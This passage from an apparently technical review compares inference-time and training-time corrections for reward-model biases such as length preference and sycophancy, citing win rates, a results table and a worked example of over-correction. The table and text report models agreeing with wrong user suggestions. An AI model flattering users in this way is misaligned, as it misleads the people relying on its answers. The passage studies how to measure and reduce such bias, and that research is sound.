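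| Sycophancy, inference-time | Projection cut agreement with wrong suggestions by 5 to 6 points | Answers with and without agreement | Final hidden states and head | Agreement with right suggestions fell by 24 points |
| Sycophancy, training-time | Success with planted phrases; mixed results on a broader benchmark | Labels for the phrase, or rewritten answers | Weights and preference data | DIR sometimes penalised the phrase; effect on correct agreement unknown |

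Many of these numbers can't be compared across rows. Kim and colleagues' win rate of 37.18% is against Llama-2-7B-chat, while Li and colleagues' 19.66% is against a much stronger GPT-4 model. Planted biases have a known cause and should be reduced to zero, but the natural preferences that SteerRM and projection address may be partly justified. Correlations with length can't serve as a common scale either, because regression's near-zero correlation was measured on the same answers used to fit it.

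Retraining takes less extra effort than people usually claim when arguing for inference-time methods. He et al. fine-tuned already trained reward models on 1,056 to 1,622 pairs, and all of their experiments fit on one GPU with 40 GB of memory. For someone who has the weights, that isn't much harder than collecting pairs for a projection or finding a suitable autoencoder. The people who can't retrain are mainly those who can only request scores from someone else's model, and the only inference-time method they can use is score calibration.

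### Using both

A developer can also correct the scores of a retrained reward model, and Fein and colleagues have in effect tried this. Their projection reduced what appeared to be an over-correction for length in recent reward models, some of whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias.

A correction measured before retraining would be too large afterwards. If retraining lowered the toy model's bonus from 0.01 points per word to 0.002, deducting the original 0.01 would leave a penalty of 0.008 per word. Developers should therefore estimate the second correction on the retrained model, using answers of equal quality.

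Training-time methods could also supply better data for inference-time edits. Kim and colleagues' rewrites, which have the same meaning but different lengths, are close to the matched pairs that a length projection needs. The explainer could reveal biases that nobody had thought to measure, and comparing its rewritten answers with the originals would identify the signal for a projection or a sparse autoencoder to remove. Fine-tuning one copy of a reward model on these pairs and using them to edit another copy would provide the missing comparison between the two approaches on the same model and data.
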